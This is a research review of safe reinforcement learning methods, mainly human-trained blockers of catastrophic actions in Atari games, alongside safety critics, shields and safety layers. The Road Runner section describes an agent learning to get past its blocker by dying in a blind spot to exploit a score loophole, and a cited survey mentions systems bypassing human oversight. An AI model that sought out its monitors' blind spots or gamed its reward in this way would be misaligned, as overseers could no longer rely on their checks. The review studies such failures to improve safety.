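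The critic relies on a chain of estimates, each computed from the next, a weakness that direct labels avoid. The designer also has to choose a discount factor instead of a radius. Srinivasan and colleagues found that the right value depended on the task, and they tuned it during a preliminary phase because tuning it on the real task would be unsafe.

That preliminary phase takes place where failures are tolerable, such as in a simulator or on a slow-moving robot. The agent learns an easier version of the task there and fails often enough to train the critic. It then moves to the real task, where the system draws several actions from the policy and discards any whose score is above a threshold. If none passes, it takes the least risky one.

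Training the critic on the agent's whole history would make it too pessimistic. An unskilled early policy may take a safe action and then fail, which makes the safe action look dangerous. Srinivasan and colleagues therefore trained the critic on the behaviour of policies it was already restraining, so that safe actions would usually be followed by safe behaviour.

The method was tested on three simulated tasks. In the first, a four-legged robot practised walking at 0.3 metres per second and then had to learn to walk at 0.4. It fell about 5 per cent of the time while learning, and an agent without a critic fell about three times as often. In the second, an agent had to navigate around lava pits on both sides of a narrow bridge, and it fell into the lava 1 per cent of the time. Its threshold controlled how much risk it took. At 0.05 it walked the long way round, and at 0.2 it crossed the bridge.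 In the third, a robot hand had to turn a cube without dropping it. The critic reduced the number of drops, but the added caution also made the hand worse at the task.

Srinivasan and colleagues proved that their agent would stay below the chosen risk throughout learning on the real task, under four assumptions that they did not impose in the experiments. One is that the critic is exactly right about every situation it has experienced. Another is that its practice data cover every state and action that it will meet later, which removes distribution shift by assumption. A third is that every state short of failure offers an action leading to another safe state. Hans and colleagues' gas turbine breaks that one, because once the humming has grown strong enough, no sequence of controls can prevent the damage. (The fourth rules out failures that an action causes only very rarely.)

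### Critics that err on the side of caution

Without a practice phase, the critic has to learn while the agent is already performing its task, and its early estimates are poor. In *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020) trained the critic to overestimate danger. They pushed up the estimated failure probability of actions that the current policy favoured and pushed it down for actions already in the replay buffer. For familiar actions, the two adjustments roughly cancel. An action that the policy favours but has rarely tried looks dangerous, so the agent tends to avoid it.

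The system compares each proposed action's estimated risk with a threshold and, if the risk is too high, draws another action, up to 100 times. It also limits how much the policy can change in one update, because a critic trained on the old policy's experience may be wrong about a very different policy. This limit addresses much the same problem as the extra term in Lipton and colleagues' appendix.

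In five simulated robot tasks, the method cut the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50 per cent compared with earlier approaches to safe exploration, and it did about as well on the tasks themselves. Bharadhwaj and colleagues acknowledged that zero failures is impossible for an agent that learns only from a signal of failure, because it must fail a few times to learn what to avoid. Even when they set the permitted failure probability to zero, the agents failed quite often at first. Average failures took about 500 episodes to drop below the specified limits.

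If the permitted failure probability falls in proportion to 1/√t over t steps of training, the total number of failures grows no faster than the square root of the training time. Training four times as long then allows at most about twice as many failures. Such an agent becomes steadily safer but still falls short of the strict standard.

### Comparing penalties with direct intervention

The experiments on intrinsic fear never tested whether its detector would have worked better by blocking actions than by lowering the reward. *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020) provides the best evidence on this, because its experiments compared several systems that used the same kind of detector in different ways. *Recovery RL* trains two policies. The task policy pursues the reward and ignores safety. When the safety critic estimates that the risk of the task policy's proposed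 action is too high, the recovery policy takes over and steers back towards safer states. The design resembles that of Hans and colleagues (2008), which also had a safety function and a backup policy, but *Recovery RL* learns both parts with neural networks and can work from camera images.

Thananjeyan and colleagues first trained the critic and the recovery policy on recorded examples of failures. For the navigation tasks, they collected these by steering the agent into the nearest obstacle. For a task where a robot arm had to pull out one block without toppling the others, they supplied 20,000 recorded steps, though 1,000 were enough for good performance. Performance dropped sharply without this initial training, but much less when they only stopped updating the critic and the recovery policy during the task.

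One of the competing systems multiplied the critic's score by a weight and subtracted it from the reward, which is essentially intrinsic fear with a better detector. Others built the score into the policy's training objective, and one of these also rejected risky actions. All of them used a critic pretrained on the same recorded failures. Thananjeyan and colleagues judged each system by its ratio of successes to violations. Across six simulated tasks, Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times better than that of the next best method. On a physical surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles, it was 3 times better, although that test had only three runs per method and fewer competitors.

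The comparison suggests that a good detector prevents more accidents when it can change the action immediately than when it only changes what the agent learns. However, the ratio rewards task success as well as safety, and Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned all the systems, including the competing ones, to score well on it. The quality of the rescue also mattered. In the block-pulling tasks, a recovery policy that planned with a learned model of the environment did well, but a model-free one did much worse.

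Intervening also creates a problem for learning. When the recovery policy replaces an unsafe action proposed by the task policy, the task policy may credit the outcome to the wrong action and keep making the same proposal. Thananjeyan and colleagues solved this by recording each outcome under the action the task policy had proposed. The task policy then learned what would happen if it proposed that action again, including the recovery policy's intervention. Without this relabelling, the agent rarely completed the task.

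When violations occurred, the recovery policy had usually already taken over, so the critic had detected the danger but the recovery policy had failed to escape it. Thananjeyan and colleagues found this encouraging because the critic could also be used to call a human supervisor where a recovery policy was too hard to learn. This would help only if the critic detected the danger early enough for the supervisor to react.

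### Safety critics in 2025 and 2026

*Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning* (2025) still uses fear as a reward signal, but more of the recent work examines how to interpret a safety critic's score and how the system should act on it.

Many critics produce scores that rank states by danger but aren't probabilities. According to *EigenSafe* (2025), this makes systems more cautious than they need to be, since a designer who wants to accept a 1 per cent risk can't tell which score represents it. The fear model had this problem because it was trained on balanced batches.

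Discounting also distorts the score. A critic that predicts failure underestimates the risk of distant failures, while one that predicts success overestimates the risk of failure. *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that estimates with a fixed discount factor underestimated the probability that an agent would reach its goal while avoiding danger, and that a correction factor removed much of this error.

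A fixed horizon avoids this distortion. Ten years after intrinsic fear, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) returned to one in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*. Their critic predicts whether a four-legged robot will avoid an episode-ending failure over the next stretch of time. Like the fear model, it takes its labels from recorded runs, but it must also keep its predictions consistent from one moment to the next. The system uses several critics and relies on the more pessimistic ones, which should help when the robot meets something unfamiliar and the critics disagree. A filter then makes the smallest change to the robot's action that improves its predicted safety.

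Ju and colleagues also trained the policy to anticipate the filter, so that fewer of its actions would need correction. In simulation, the robots had fewer catastrophic failures under random movement errors, external pushes and changes of terrain, and their task performance stayed competitive.

Learning from failures remains common. The method in *Arrive and Survive* (2026) learns to reach goals safely from one bit of information, whether the episode ended in failure. An existing method had overestimated an agent's prospects because it did not account for the future the agent loses when it fails. Correcting this improved survival and success in navigation and walking tasks. The method doesn't directly handle harms that don't end the episode, such as a robot scratching the furniture.

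*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) rejects the idea of a permitted failure rate, because an agent can satisfy a limit on its average rate of failure and still have a rare catastrophe in an individual run. It proposes a filter that corrects every unsafe action and allows no failures. It defines failure using a safety margin that is negative in every unacceptable state, much like the distance from water that Leike and colleagues gave their island robot.

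## How does a blocker learn from human interventions?

A blocker learns by imitating a human overseer, who watches a new agent and stops each catastrophic action before it reaches the environment. A program records every decision the overseer makes, and a neural network trains on the record until it can take over. The network therefore gets its examples without any catastrophe having to happen. Intrinsic fear and the safety critics, by contrast, learned from failures that had occurred, either in the real world or in simulation.

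### A person between the agent and its environment

In *Agent-Agnostic Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Salvatier and colleagues (2017) designed the arrangement that HIRL later used. Most schemes for human advice at the time were tied to a particular learning algorithm. For example, a person might supply Q-values, which only help an agent that uses them. Researchers usually try many algorithms on a hard problem, so they would have to adapt the advice scheme to each one.

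Abel and colleagues instead put a "protocol program" between the agent and the environment. An agent takes in a state and a reward and puts out an action. The protocol program has the same inputs and outputs, so it can stand in for the agent. It consults the real agent and the human, and can change the state the agent sees, the reward it receives or the action that reaches the environment. It needs no access to the agent's inner workings. The drawback of this generality is that the agent can't ask the person useful questions, and the person can't fit the advice to what the agent already knows.

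The program prevents catastrophes by pruning actions, which means removing them from the agent's options. In Abel and colleagues' example, an agent on a grid earns 1 for reaching a goal and loses 200 for falling into lava. When the agent tries to step into the lava, the program keeps the action from reaching the environment and returns the agent's current square with a reward of −200 or lower. The agent can learn to avoid the lava from this penalty as it would from falling in, and any algorithm that learns from rewards can use the experience.

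An overseer with imperfect knowledge might prune the best action by mistake. Abel and colleagues showed how to avoid this when the overseer's Q-value estimates are all within β of the true values. The program prunes an action only if its estimate is more than 2β below the highest estimate for that state. The best action always survives, because its estimate is at most β too low and the highest estimate is at most β too high.

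The rule also allows some worse actions. The overseer may have overrated an allowed action by β and underrated the best one by β, and the rule permits a gap of 2β between the estimated values of the two actions. The allowed action's true value can therefore be up to 4β below the best. In the lava example, the rule would still keep the agent out of the lava if the overseer's estimates were wrong by almost 50.

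(The paper states the 4β limit for the agent's whole future return, but the proof covers only a single action followed by perfect play. An agent that made such a mistake at every step could lose up to 4β/(1 − γ).)

Abel and colleagues tested pruning on two simple problems. One was Catcher, a simplified version of Pong in which the agent receives numbers describing the game instead of a picture. They gave the paddle a speed limit and treated exceeding it as a catastrophe, with a large penalty. After 400,000 actions, an ordinary agent had learned to respect the limit and scored nearly as well as an agent with pruning. But its total return over the whole period was about five times worse, because it had to break the limit to learn about it.

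The other experiment used pruning to speed up learning. A taxi on a ten-by-ten grid had to pick up and deliver a passenger, and the program pruned the drop-off action whenever the passenger was aboard and the taxi was not at the destination. An ordinary Q-learning agent collected substantially more reward with pruning. R-MAX, a model-based algorithm, effectively solved the task within a few episodes.

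No human took part in either experiment. In Catcher, a program compared the paddle's speed with the limit. The results suggest that agents can learn well while something blocks their actions, but they are not evidence that a network can learn from a person which actions to block.

Abel and colleagues described that step in an appendix. In a small environment, the program can store every blocked pair of state and action in a table, and the overseer can leave after the agent has attempted each catastrophic action once. A table is impractical for camera images and video games, so they proposed training a classifier on the overseer's decisions, which HIRL later did.

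### The steps of HIRL

HIRL starts with an untrained agent, a game slowed down enough for a person to follow, and an overseer who watches every frame. Two of the researchers, Saunders and Sastry, did this job themselves. Each step of the game goes as follows:

1. The overseer sees the current state s and the agent's proposed action a.
2. If the action is safe, the overseer lets it through. If it is catastrophic, the overseer sends a safe action a* to the game instead.
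3. After a block, the agent receives a penalty r* in place of the reward that a* earned.
4. The program stores s and a with a label recording whether the overseer blocked the action.

*Learning Human Preferences Safely and Efficiently*, Evans's set of slides on the project, illustrates an intervention with Pong. The paddle is moving towards the forbidden zone at the bottom of the screen. The overseer allows one "down" because there is still room. When the agent proposes another, the overseer blocks it and sends "up" instead.

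The agent records a penalty for "down", although the paddle moved up. In effect, the game has a new rule that pressing "down" at that height brings a penalty and moves the paddle up. Saunders and colleagues considered whether such rules might make a game harder to learn, but saw no such effect when they compared HIRL with agents that received penalties without blocking.

In the general scheme, the overseer continues supervising until the blocker performs well on decisions held back from its training data. In the experiments, this phase lasted four and a half hours. The researchers then paused the game, trained the blocker and replaced the overseer with it. The game ran at normal speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

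The blocker never hands control back to the agent, however well the agent behaves, because random exploration or forgetting could bring back a catastrophic action at any time. As Saunders and colleagues pointed out in a shorter version of the paper, the blocker itself stays fixed after it takes over from the overseer, so it can't forget its examples as catastrophes become rare. But it also can't learn from anything the agent does later unless the overseer labels more examples.

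HIRL's penalty can make useful examples harder to collect. In Space Invaders, where shooting the defensive barriers counted as a catastrophe, the agent started each episode at the left of the screen. After the overseer had blocked it from shooting the left barrier a few times, it stayed to the left of that barrier, where it avoided penalties. For many episodes, the overseer had no shots at the middle and right barriers to label. Saunders and colleagues estimated that waiting for enough of these shots would take 70 hours, so they alternated between starting the agent at the left, centre and right, and went back to the normal start once the overseer had finished.

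### What the network learns from

The blocker is a convolutional neural network, a type commonly used for images. Its first layers slide small filters across the picture, and each filter responds to a particular pattern, such as the edge of a paddle, wherever it appears. The input is a colour image of 105 by 80 pixels, more detailed than the 42 by 42 greyscale image the agent receives in Pong and Road Runner.

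After the last convolutional layer, the program adds the agent's proposed action, coded as a row of zeros with a single 1 marking that action. The remaining layers combine the image with the action and produce the score. The network needs both because, in the same Pong image, "up" can be safe and "down" catastrophic. A single image doesn't show how fast anything is moving, but this matters less for locally avoidable catastrophes.

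The networks were tiny. The Pong network had two convolutional layers with four filters each, followed by two layers of ten units. The other games used four convolutional layers with 16 filters, followed by two layers of 20 units. These larger networks also used dropout, which switches off a random half of the units at each training step to make memorising the examples less likely.

Training minimises cross-entropy, a measure of error. If the network gives an action the score p, the error is −log p when the overseer blocked the action and −log(1 − p) when the overseer allowed it. A blocked action adds 0.11 to the error if its score is 0.9, and 4.6 if its score is 0.01.

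Because most actions are safe, a network can achieve a low average error by giving nearly every action a low score. For Space Invaders and Road Runner, Saunders and colleagues therefore weighted the examples so that blocked and allowed actions had equal total weight. If one action in 100 is catastrophic, each catastrophic example gets 99 times the weight of a safe one. As with the fear model's balanced batches, the score is no longer a true probability, but this does little harm because a blocker only has to compare the score with a threshold.

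Heavy weighting also makes labelling mistakes more damaging. An overseer who reacts one frame late labels a catastrophic action as safe, and one who blocks a harmless action by accident creates an example that may count as much as dozens of correct ones. For the same two games, Saunders and colleagues cleaned the labels by reviewing recorded episodes and checking frames where the trained blocker disagreed with the overseer. In Road Runner, 20 minutes of corrections and a round of retraining made the blocker far more reliable. Checking disagreements is quick, but it misses mistakes that the blocker has learned to reproduce.

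### What happens instead of the blocked action

Ideally, the blocker would also learn from the overseer which safe action to substitute. Saunders and colleagues used two simpler methods instead, because learning the substitutions would have made the learning problem harder and seemed unlikely to change their conclusions.

One way to replace a blocked action is with a fixed substitute chosen in advance. In Pong, the blocker always sends "up". In Space Invaders, it sends the agent's own action without the shot, so an agent that tries to move left while firing only moves left. This works when someone can name an action that is safe whenever the blocker intervenes. In more complicated cases, the overseer could supply a table of substitutes.

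The other method, used in Road Runner, is to make the agent choose again. The agent receives a penalty for each blocked action and proposes another until the blocker allows one. Nobody has to specify a safe action, which is useful in a game where the right direction to run presumably depends on where the pursuing Coyote is.

The blocker always allows the action with the lowest score, because if it rejected every action, the agent would keep choosing forever. It will therefore allow a catastrophic action if every available action is catastrophic, or if it wrongly gives a catastrophic action the lowest score.

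### Choosing the threshold

The blocker stops any action that scores above a threshold. After training the blocker, Saunders and colleagues tried to set this threshold low enough to catch every catastrophic action they had collected.

To illustrate the choice with invented numbers, suppose an overseer has labelled 10,000 actions by a mopping robot, and 100 of them were catastrophic.

| Threshold | Catastrophic actions missed, out of 100 | Safe actions blocked, out of 9,900 |
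|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 60 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 400 |
| 0.01 | 0 | 2,500 |

The blocker classifies 99.3 per cent of the actions correctly at a threshold of 0.5, and only 75 per cent at 0.01. But 0.01 is the better choice under the strict standard, because each of the six misses at 0.5 could be a short circuit. Even the zero misses in the last row don't guarantee that the blocker will catch every catastrophic action, because a blocker that misses 3 per cent of them would still catch all 100 in a test like this about one time in 20.

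Whether the robot can still learn its job depends on where the false positives occur. If they are scattered across the floor, the robot can usually clean the same spot with a different stroke. If the blocker stops every stroke within half a metre of a wall, the edges of the room will stay dirty however long the robot trains, because a fixed network gives the same image and action the same score every time. The penalties also teach the robot to stay away from walls, so it may stop trying strokes that the blocker would have allowed.

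Eysenbach, Gu and colleagues (2017), in *Leave no Trace*, measured this effect with a different kind of detector. They trained a second policy to return the agent to its starting point, scored each action by how likely a return looked, and blocked actions that scored too low. In a small gridworld, raising the required score from 0 to 0.4 reduced the number of times the agent got irreversibly stuck by 78 per cent, without increasing the time it took to solve the task. With stricter requirements, versions of the system that used the average or lowest score from several networks never solved the task. A version that blocked an action only when every network gave it a low score continued to explore efficiently.

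In Pong, the blocker had to start blocking the "down" action within a narrow range of distances from the forbidden zone. An earlier draft of the HIRL paper, excerpted in Evans's slides, plots the blocker's scores against the paddle's distance from that zone. The overseer had never let the paddle get closer than 20 units, so the blocker needed to block "down" just above 20. Blocking it much beyond 23 would have restricted the agent needlessly. The blocker in that draft was overly cautious, and the agent scored slightly lower than one that was only penalised, though it still mastered the game.

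The same plot includes distances below 20, which never appeared in the training data. The blocker still stopped every "down" there, although its scores were weaker. It also stopped most "up" actions, which was pointless because the substitute action was also "up". The network had apparently learned that being low on the screen is bad, as well as moving down from there.

Evans suggested that overseers could add a safety margin by blocking well before an action becomes dangerous. This would protect against slow reactions and might give the network a simpler rule to learn. But overseers would be deliberately labelling some safe actions as catastrophic, so the agent would lose some freedom even if the blocker copied the overseer perfectly.

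Raising the threshold gradually was enough in Saunders and colleagues' experiments, but it can't work if a catastrophic action scores lower than a safe action that the task requires. If the catastrophic action scores 0.2 and the safe one scores 0.3, any threshold that stops the first also stops the second, and only a better blocker can fix the problem.

### Other ways to overrule an agent

Around the same time, several groups built systems that could overrule an agent. These systems differed mainly in where their knowledge of danger came from. *Deep Learning of Robotic Tasks without a Simulator* (Hilleli and El-Yaniv, 2016) used a driving instructor, *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) used logical rules, and *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) used physical measurements such as temperature or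 distance.

| Design | Who supplies the labels or rules | What the system judges | What an alarm does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saunders and colleagues' blocker | An overseer, by intervening | The proposed action in the current state | Sends a substitute or makes the agent choose again |
| Hilleli and El-Yaniv's safety network | An instructor, by demonstrating safe and unsafe driving | The current state | Hands control to a safe policy until the danger has passed |
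| Alshiekh and colleagues' shield | Engineers, as logical rules and a simplified model of the environment | The proposed action, or every available action | Replaces the action, or removes it before the agent chooses |
| Eysenbach and colleagues' learned reset | Nobody labels dangers; the agent learns from its own attempts to return | The proposed action in the current state | Hands control to the reset policy |
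| Dalal and colleagues' safety layer | Engineers set limits; a model learns from recorded actions | The proposed action in the current state | Makes the smallest change that respects the limits |

Hilleli and El-Yaniv's agent learned to steer a car in a realistic racing game. The instructor collected examples of danger by deliberately alternating between driving safely and driving on or over the edge of the road. This produces unsafe examples much faster than waiting for an agent's mistakes, but it only works if someone can demonstrate the danger without being hurt.

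When the network classified a state as unsafe, a policy trained on about two hours of human driving took over. Early in training, this reduced accidents from 67 to 47 per 15,000 frames, compared with an agent that had the same head start from human driving but no safety network. Over the last two thirds of training, it reduced the average from 44.5 to 23.3. Because the network classified only the state, the human-trained policy took over even when the agent was about to steer back onto the road.

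A shield needs no examples, because a program computes it by treating the problem as a game against the environment and finding every state from which the controller can always stay safe. Alshiekh and colleagues illustrate this with a water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Opening the valve lets in up to 2 litres per second, and the valve must then stay open for at least three seconds. If no water leaves the tank during that time, the level can rise by 6 litres, so the shield forbids opening the valve when the level is above 93. Unlike the HIRL blocker, the shield can prevent catastrophes that are not locally avoidable.

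The engineers must be able to write down both the rules and a model that allows for everything the environment might do. Alshiekh and colleagues called the need for such a model their method's main downside. For the Atari game Seaquest, they read the submarine's depth and oxygen from the game's internal memory, while a HIRL blocker would have to recognise both from the screen image.

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) later used this requirement to separate methods with hard guarantees from those without. Under a hard guarantee, the safety check may reject safe actions (false positives) but must never approve an unsafe one (a false negative). A low threshold makes a learned blocker less likely to approve unsafe actions, but nothing proves that it never will.

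Researchers have also reached different conclusions about whether to penalise an agent for blocked actions. Alshiekh and colleagues tried both. Without a penalty, the agent credits the blocked action with the reward its substitute earned, and nothing trains it to stop proposing unsafe actions. Yet in one gridworld, the only version that found the best route had no penalty and let the agent submit three actions in order of preference, from which the shield took the first safe one. In Krasowski and colleagues' tests on a pendulum and a simulated quadrotor, however, adding a penalty improved learning.

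Another reason to penalise catastrophic proposals in HIRL is that the blocker is imperfect, so each proposal risks a false negative. Alshiekh and colleagues could let the agent keep proposing unsafe actions because their shield would stop all of them, provided their model was right.

Dalal and colleagues dealt with continuous actions, such as how much power to give a motor, where a small correction is often enough. Their model predicts how an action will change a measured quantity:

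next value ≈ current value + g(s) · a,

where a neural network calculates the sensitivity g(s) from the current state. Suppose, to take invented numbers, that a server room is at 26 degrees with a limit of 27, and each unit of computing load adds 2 degrees. If the agent proposes a load of 0.8, the model predicts 27.6 degrees, so the safety layer reduces the load to 0.5, the highest value that respects the limit.

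The model learned from 1,000 episodes of random actions for each task. In four simulated tasks with ten runs each, agents with the safety layer then never broke a limit while learning. Agents trained with penalties alone broke limits at all six safety margins that Dalal and colleagues tried. Krasowski and colleagues still class the method as probabilistic, because a learned model can fail to detect an unsafe action.

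Dalal and colleagues also found that when they collected data by repeating one random action throughout each episode, the model's predictions became more accurate but the safety layer worked less well. They concluded that the variety of the data mattered more than the error on held-out examples. In HIRL, the human overseer decides when to hand over to the blocker based on its performance on held-out examples, which come from the same early period of training as the examples it learned from.

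## How well did the blocker work in Atari games?

With a blocker in place, the agents in the HIRL experiments learned Pong and Space Invaders without causing any catastrophes. In Road Runner, the blocker cut the death rate by 98 per cent. An earlier version had failed late in training, when the agent learned a way of dying that the blocker did not detect.

### The three games

An Atari agent's death does no real harm, so Saunders and colleagues had to choose which outcomes to treat as catastrophic: entering a forbidden zone in Pong, shooting the player's own defensive barriers in Space Invaders, and losing a life on Level 1 of Road Runner.

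All three catastrophes are locally avoidable, so the overseer didn't need to be good at the game, only to notice that a catastrophe was imminent and know an action that would avert it. Evans doubted that blocking would work in some Atari games, because avoiding every death while still scoring would require playing very well from the start.

The test was easy in other ways too. The researchers chose catastrophes for Pong and Space Invaders that a network could easily learn to recognise. In all three games, the catastrophe can happen near the start, so the overseers could collect examples within a few hours. Training lasted about 16 million frames in Pong and 7 million in Space Invaders.

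| Game | Learning method | Catastrophes without oversight | Catastrophes under the blocker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | A3C | More than 10,000 | None |
| Space Invaders | Double DQN, a refinement of DQN | More than 10,000 | None |
| Road Runner | A3C | More than 10,000 (0.005 per frame) | 0.0001 per frame |

Agents trained without oversight caused many catastrophes, but the reasons differed between games. Entering the forbidden zone in Pong carries no penalty in the ordinary game, so agents don't learn to avoid it from the score. In the other two games, agents do have a reason to avoid the catastrophe, but these agents never became good enough to learn how.

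### No catastrophes in two games

An agent can avoid catastrophes by doing nothing useful, so its score matters too. Saunders and colleagues described the blocked agents' performance in Pong and Space Invaders as impressive. They also reported that reward rose faster and ended much higher than for agents that were penalised but not blocked.

Part of that advantage may come from how they measured reward. The Space Invaders curves in Saunders and colleagues' shorter paper run far below zero. Scores in that game can't be negative, so the curves appear to include the penalties. An agent that kept shooting its barriers would then have a low reward even if it hit just as many aliens. An earlier draft, excerpted in Evans's slides, gives a more modest account of Pong, in which the blocked and penalised agents mastered the game equally fast and both took longer than an agent playing without a forbidden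 zone. Blocking therefore seems to have hindered the agents only a little, but the evidence that it improves play is weak.

In Space Invaders, the blocker might have ruled out a good tactic, which is to shoot a narrow slit through a barrier and attack from behind it. The DQN agent didn't appear to use this tactic even when it was free to, so forbidding it didn't hurt the agent's performance. It might have hurt a stronger agent's.

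The zero in Pong is less conclusive than it looks. The draft reports no catastrophes over ten million frames, but once the agent had mastered the game, it attempted one only about once in 100,000 frames. At that rate, ten million frames contain about 100 attempts. A blocker that misses 1 per cent of attempts would still have a 37 per cent chance of stopping all 100. (The agent made more frequent attempts early in training, so the real test was somewhat harder than this.)

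### Other agents in Pong

In a more demanding test, Saunders and colleagues applied the same Pong blocker, whose examples had all come from one A3C agent, to other agents. These were A3C agents with different network designs and training settings, a Double DQN agent, and an A3C agent they called "catastrophe loving", which they had previously trained on a modified version of Pong that rewarded entering the forbidden zone.

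The blocker stopped every attempt by every agent to enter the zone, and all the agents still mastered Pong. Researchers who try several algorithms would therefore not need to supervise each one from the beginning. The blocker had to intervene much more often with the catastrophe-loving agent than it would with an ordinary one, because that agent initially tended to head for the zone.

Pong is a favourable case for this kind of transfer because the blocker needs little more than the paddle's height and the proposed action, and a low paddle looks the same whichever agent controls it. The catastrophe-loving agent had also learned to seek the catastrophe in a game where it could enter the zone freely, so it had no reason to prefer situations in which this blocker would make a mistake. Road Runner provided a harder test, with an agent that had reason to seek out the blocker's mistakes, though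 the researchers had not planned it.

### Why dying pays in Road Runner

In Road Runner, the player starts with three lives and can lose one to the Coyote, a truck, a land mine, a cliff or a falling rock, according to *OCAtari* (2023), a set of tools for studying agents in Atari games. *Principled Exploration via Optimistic Bootstrapping and Backward Induction* (2021) lists the main rewards as 100 points for picking up birdseed and 1,000 for getting the Coyote run over. On Level 1, the main danger is touching the Coyote, which the player can avoid by running away.

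If the bird dies at the right moment, the game sends it back to repeat part of Level 1. Reinforcement learning agents often exploit this, because an agent that has learned to collect points there can earn more by repeating it than by going on to Level 2, which takes a long time to master. Saunders and colleagues called this the "score exploit".

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the repeated stretch is worth 3,000 points, while an unpractised agent would earn 500 in the same time on Level 2. Dying then earns the agent 2,500 more points in the short run. An agent that persisted with Level 2 might eventually score far more, but it would first score lower for a long period, and training discourages that. Saunders and colleagues remarked that a human player would never get stuck in this way.

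Other agents found the exploit too. *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations* (2017) reports that agents typically reach superhuman scores in Road Runner through an exploit that differs greatly from human play. The best human demonstration in that study scored 20,200.

A blocker that caught every death on Level 1 would have removed the exploit. But the blocker's task was harder than in Pong, because the reward pushed the agent towards the catastrophe.

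### How the agent got past the blocker

The Road Runner blocker seemed to work at first. Deaths were rare early in training, apart from a few brief spikes when the blocker missed some. Reward fell during these spikes, so the agent was not yet benefiting from the deaths.

After 16 million frames, the death rate climbed almost to the level of an agent with no oversight. Saunders and colleagues watched videos of the agent and found that the blocker was still stopping the usual form of the exploit, but the agent had found another. It followed the screen's upper edge as far as the top right corner, then stayed there until the Coyote caught it. The Road Runner looks different there from anywhere else on the road, which is presumably why the blocker failed to detect the danger. An even earlier version of the blocker had also failed, and the agent had found different ways to die.

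The researchers then checked the blocker's 20,000 training frames for labelling mistakes, spent 20 minutes correcting them, and retrained the network. The average death rate fell by a factor of 20.

| Road Runner agent | Deaths per frame | Deaths in a million frames |
|---|---|---|
| No oversight | 0.005 | 5,000 |
| Blocker before the corrections | 0.002 | 2,000 |
| Blocker after the corrections | 0.0001 | 100 |

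Compared with no oversight, the corrected blocker prevented 49 out of 50 deaths, but it still let through one every 10,000 frames. A car that made ten decisions a second and had fatal accidents at that rate would have one about every 17 minutes. In Road Runner, the method failed under the strict standard.

It is not obvious why the corrections helped so much, since they changed the labels on old frames but added no new pictures of the top right corner. The labeling mistakes may have prevented the network from learning a general rule, such as that staying near the Coyote is dangerous wherever the bird is. Or the retrained network may have had different blind spots, which the agent didn't happen to find before training ended. The lower death rate is consistent with both explanations, but only the first would give much confidence that the blocker would work in a longer run.

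The researchers checked the labels and fixed the problem because the agent had already died thousands of times. Outside a game, they would have needed to find the mistakes before the blocker took over.

The three-page version that Saunders and colleagues published in 2018 covers only Pong and Space Invaders. It omits Road Runner, so it gives a more favourable picture of HIRL than the full paper, where they call the results a mixed success.

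### How an agent can find errors without intending to

An adversarial example is an input that makes a neural network give a wrong answer. Usually an attacker constructs one on purpose, for instance by calculating which small changes to an image will mislead the network. Saunders and colleagues described the Road Runner agent as carrying out a random search for adversarial examples. The search needs no plan, because it follows from the way the agent learns:

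1. Random exploration occasionally takes the agent somewhere unusual.
2. If it tries to die there and the blocker recognises the danger, the agent receives a penalty and becomes less likely to do the same again.
3. If the blocker misses the danger, the agent dies, repeats part of Level 1 and collects more points. Training then makes the whole sequence more likely.

In the third case, the agent also escapes the penalty. Once the human overseer has left, the blocker decides both which actions to stop and which to penalise, so a catastrophic action it misses is neither stopped nor penalised.

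Over millions of frames, this process discourages every way of dying that the blocker detects and strengthens any that it doesn't. The agent receives no description of the blocker and doesn't need to represent it as something to fool. Saunders and colleagues wrote that such agents "intentionally" kill themselves, but the word describes a regular pattern of behaviour and doesn't imply that the agent had any concept of death or of a supervisor.

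A rough calculation shows how an agent can find a blind spot that the human missed. Suppose random exploration leads the agent into a particular blind spot once in a million frames. A set of 20,000 labelled frames would have a 2 per cent chance of containing it, but the agent would reach it about 16 times in 16 million frames. If the agent gains reward on any of those visits, it becomes more likely to return.

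This also makes a blocker's average error rate misleading. A blocker that recognises the danger in 999 out of 1,000 positions would do very well in a test that drew positions at random, but an agent that had learned to go to the remaining position could get past it every time.

Similar behaviour is common in systems that learn from rewards. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 accounts of surprising behaviour from across machine learning, including systems that bypassed human oversight in physical manipulation tasks. It traces many of these surprises to the gap between what designers want and the reward they specify. For example, a home robot rewarded for reducing visible clutter may hide things under the table.

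Road Runner's catastrophes were more varied than those in the other two games, and the agent was rewarded for causing them. Either difference could explain why the blocker failed. A blocker might still work if catastrophes were varied but unrewarded, or rewarded but as simple as the one in Pong. An experiment could test this by rewarding a Pong agent for entering the forbidden zone and training it for millions of frames with the blocker in place. The catastrophe-loving agent came close to this test, but it was rewarded for entering the zone only during its earlier training.

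A larger blocker trained on more varied examples might have recognised the danger in the corner. The experiments used only three games and small networks, so they can't show how often a better blocker would miss dangers like this one.

### Later versions of the scheme

Saunders and colleagues released their code, but two later groups that tested HIRL built their own versions in other environments. Those later studies therefore test the general idea but are not replications of the Atari experiments.

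*Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention* (Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues, 2019) used two small gridworlds. The agent had to avoid fire in one and water in the other, which was Leike and colleagues' island. A human blocked unsafe moves for up to 1,000 steps, and a trained blocker then took over. With an ordinary policy-gradient agent, the blocker reduced catastrophes from 162 to 54 in the fire gridworld and from 188 to 157 in the island gridworld.

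Prakash and colleagues deliberately left the blocker imperfect so that differences between the agents would be visible. Even so, one blocker did surprisingly poorly in use. Trained on 1,000 steps of a model-free agent's behaviour, it caught 96 per cent of catastrophic moves in held-out examples from the island, but reduced catastrophes by only a sixth when deployed. Distribution shift may account for some of the difference. Another likely reason is that a fixed blocker makes the same mistake whenever the agent returns to the same square, so a single missed move can lead to many catastrophes.

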